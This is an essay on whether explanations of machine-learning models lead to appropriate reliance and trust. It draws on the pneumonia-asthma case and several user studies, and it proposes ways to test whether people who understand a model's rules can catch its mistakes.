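People rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Trustworthiness is a property of the model in a particular use. A bank is right to rely on a trustworthy loan model even if every clerk dislikes it.

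Simply following a model more often can look like better judgement. Suppose the loan model makes the right decision for 75% of applicants, and clerks decide each case after seeing its recommendation. An explanation of the model could change their behaviour in two ways:

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 80% | 80% | 65% |
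| After it, if they follow all advice more often | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| After it, if they become selective | 85% | 30% | 81% |

In the second row, the clerks make more correct decisions, although they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Their decisions improve only because the model is usually right, and the same change would make them worse if the model were usually wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found this pattern in a preregistered experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate by making them follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Attempts to improve it, by explanations or other means, succeeded in seven, made it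 worse in five and had no clear effect in six. The last step in Hoffman and colleagues' chain from explanation to trust therefore needs separate evidence in each case.

### A rule that was easy to state and dangerous to use

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

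*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was really in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that made them look low-risk.

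Suppose a researcher had asked nurses how this model works and graded their accounts against its actual rules. A nurse who wrote that asthma lowers the predicted risk would have got full credit for that rule, while one who assumed that asthma raises it would have lost marks for an answer that is medically sound but wrong about the model. If every nurse had scored 100%, the rule would have been very easy to learn, but the model would have been just as dangerous. The score alone would not have revealed the problem, though anyone with medical knowledge who read the accounts would have seen it at once.

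Accuracy on test data would not have exposed the fault either. Patients in the test data had received the same care as those in the training data, so the prediction that most patients with asthma would survive was correct.

The same rule could be suitable for another purpose. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how much money to set aside for patients who survive. A model that predicts fewer deaths among patients with asthma is more accurate for that purpose, because hospitals will go on treating them intensively. A researcher can therefore call a model trustworthy only for a stated use, but the match score is the same whatever the use.

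### Being able to object

However, people found the fault because they could read the rule. Caruana recalls that the rule surprised the researchers and that nobody needs a medical background to question it. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor and worked out why the data suggested the opposite.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it for asthma, but decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each factor a weight. This model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see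 the weight and change it.

The choice meant accepting lower accuracy. On one of the project's datasets, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosive patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to train a newer kind of readable model, which shows the effect of most factors in separate graphs. Its AUC was slightly higher than a random forest's (0.857 compared with 0.846). It had also learned the asthma pattern, and it treated a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease as signs of lower risk. Researchers on the original project had not noticed these last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

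An expert can delete or redraw such a graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives patients with asthma an average risk, and calls the edit conservative because their true risk is arguably higher.

A high match score is useful evidence that people are able to object to a model's rules, but it doesn't show that they will. A clerk could correctly write that the loan model refuses people from two postcodes without wondering whether it should. However, Saha and colleagues found that people who understood a fairness rule better were slightly more likely to dislike it. After asking people to explain the rules, the researcher can ask a second question, such as "Which of these rules would you change, and why?" Someone who knows lending needs to grade those answers separately, since a clerk may also object to a rule that is surprising but sound.

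### Explanations and trust

Several recent studies measured both people's understanding of a model and their trust in it, with mixed results on whether trust follows understanding. A researcher therefore can't take high trust as a sign that people have learned how the model works.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker until it produced a soft-boiled egg. An AI recommended settings using Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of earlier settings to choose the next ones. The recommendations were slightly off, so people had to correct them. Everyone cooked three eggs without an explanation, then three more with a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text about which settings to change.

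The average score on a trust questionnaire, which runs from 19 to 95, rose from 58.6 to 61.2. It rose with all three formats, with no significant difference between them. The share of perfect eggs also rose, from 29% to 54%, and people agreed more strongly that they understood how the cooker worked (3.70 out of 5, up from 3.12). But people's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to what they know, and nobody had to describe how the cooker worked.

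Trust and understanding did not seem to rise together. The trust questionnaire has a separate set of questions about whether the system is understandable and predictable, and scores on these did not rise significantly. Scores for reliability and familiarity did, and so did people's general inclination to trust automation, which a few hints about an egg cooker shouldn't change much. Since the explanations always came second, some of the increase in trust may have come from practice or from satisfaction at getting the eggs right. The explanations were also truthful, so the study can't show whether false ones would have raised trust as much.

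Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three types of explanation for a model that warns when a hospital patient is likely to deteriorate. One type scored how much each measurement had contributed to the warning, another showed what would have to change for the warning to disappear, and the third gave a rule. After each explanation, the clinicians rated on a scale from −2 to 2 whether it had increased their trust in the model's predictions and their understanding of the model:

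| Explanation | More trust | More understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution scores | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Changes that would remove the warning | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Trust and understanding rose together in this study, but both were self-reported, so a generally good impression of an explanation could have raised both ratings. The study also had no false alarms, because the model rated all five invented patients as high risk and an expert had confirmed that clinicians would agree. More trust was reasonable in these cases, but the study didn't test whether clinicians would trust a mistaken warning less.

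A third study, *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026), showed four intensive-care physicians a mock-up of an AI that recommends settings for ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe. One display gave simplified rules that approximated how the AI had arrived at its recommendation. The physicians correctly described what the display showed, and three of them rated it easy to understand (the fourth didn't answer), but all four considered it unsuitable for clinical work.

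The physicians feared that the rules would make the AI look simpler than it was, and that less experienced colleagues would learn unvalidated medical rules from it. Two wrote of "false security", and a third of a false sense of understanding the model. Four physicians who had all taken part in the project's earlier design work can't represent the profession, and they were judging a drawing rather than a working system. But their objection applies directly to match scores. If the simplified rules were the reference, a colleague who repeated them would get full marks, and the high score would reinforce the false sense of security.

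### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

Even an entirely faithful explanation can mislead people about things it doesn't cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of simple models that predict whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease. There were four types:

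- a chart of how important each factor is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one person changes as two factors vary
- a statement of which changes would alter one person's prediction
- the model itself, as a decision tree or an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart shows that the model relies heavily on glucose, but not whether a higher value of any feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. The right answer to a statement that higher body mass index and insulin would raise the risk was therefore "cannot infer".

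People judged the settled statement correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the statement of changes and 50% with the model itself. They did worse on the open statements. They were right 39% of the time with the statement of changes, and the published regression implies about 20% to 27% for the other three types. Guessing among three answers would give 33%. So the two explanations people understood best, the map and the importance chart, were among those they over-interpreted most often. Some people may have judged the open statements from what they already knew about diabetes.

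People who did well on the settled statements were no better at recognising the open ones. A match score mainly measures knowledge of the settled statements, so it can't show whether someone recognises the open ones. Confidence doesn't help either, because people who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance chart or from the model itself were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

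A match score should therefore come with a test of whether people know the model's limits. A clerk could know all four propositions in the engineer's reference for the updated loan model and still believe that the model works as well for farmers paid once a year as for people with a monthly salary. If the engineer knows that nobody has tested this, the reference should include that fact as a fifth proposition. The researcher can also test clerks on a mix of statements that the explanation settles and statements that it leaves open, such as "Most of the people the model refuses would have failed to repay". The researcher should score the two kinds separately, because a clerk who always answers "can't tell" will get all the open statements right and all the settled ones wrong.

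This test matters more when people ask for shorter explanations, because they then have to fill in more of the rule themselves. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 32 of 38 clinicians preferred to see only the few most important conditions of a rule, which is understandable on a busy ward.

### What else a claim of trustworthiness needs

The bank first needs to know how often the model is right about the applicants it now gets. The 75% in the earlier example was based on the assumption that the bank knew this. It is hard to find out, because the bank learns whether the people it approves repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. It could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repay. Caruana and colleagues note that in medicine it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.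 Reading the model's rules may then be one of the few ways to find a fault before it harms someone.

Average accuracy can also hide serious errors about small groups, such as patients with asthma, so the bank should report results for different kinds of applicants.

For a high match score to show that a model is trustworthy, the reference must also be faithful to the model in use. In the pneumonia project, the readable rules revealed the asthma problem but contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes that the neural network had learned to treat both as signs of lower risk. If the readable rules had been the reference for the network, a doctor could have scored 100% without learning of either danger. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* that an explanation can be wrong even when the advice is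 right, so good advice from a model does not prove that its explanation is faithful.

Next, the researcher should test the model on cases that were rare or missing in its training data. Caruana and colleagues' readable model predicted a lower risk for patients over 100 than for those slightly younger, probably because the data included so few of them. The heart rate data had a bigger gap, with no recorded rates between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the rate was entered as zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. If another hospital entered a healthy rate of 80, that value would be new to the model, even though a doctor would find it ordinary. An explanation of how the model treats very fast or slow heart rates would not reveal this problem.

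Finally, the researcher should test whether people notice when the model is wrong about the world, for instance about whether someone will repay. The model always follows its own rules, so it can't be wrong in that sense. Clerks could see the model's recommendations for 40 past applications with known outcomes, ten of them mistaken, and then decide each application. Some of the mistakes should come from a questionable rule that the clerks could know about, such as one about postcodes, and others from causes that knowing the rules wouldn't reveal, such as a mistyped income.

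Half of the clerks, chosen at random, would read the engineer's explanation first. If they overrule more of the mistakes caused by the postcode rule than the other clerks, without overruling more good recommendations, knowing the rules helps them supervise the model. The bank might then decide to use a model with a known fault while it works on a repair. If the clerks who read the explanation catch no more mistakes than the others, their high match scores are no reason to rely on them as a safeguard.
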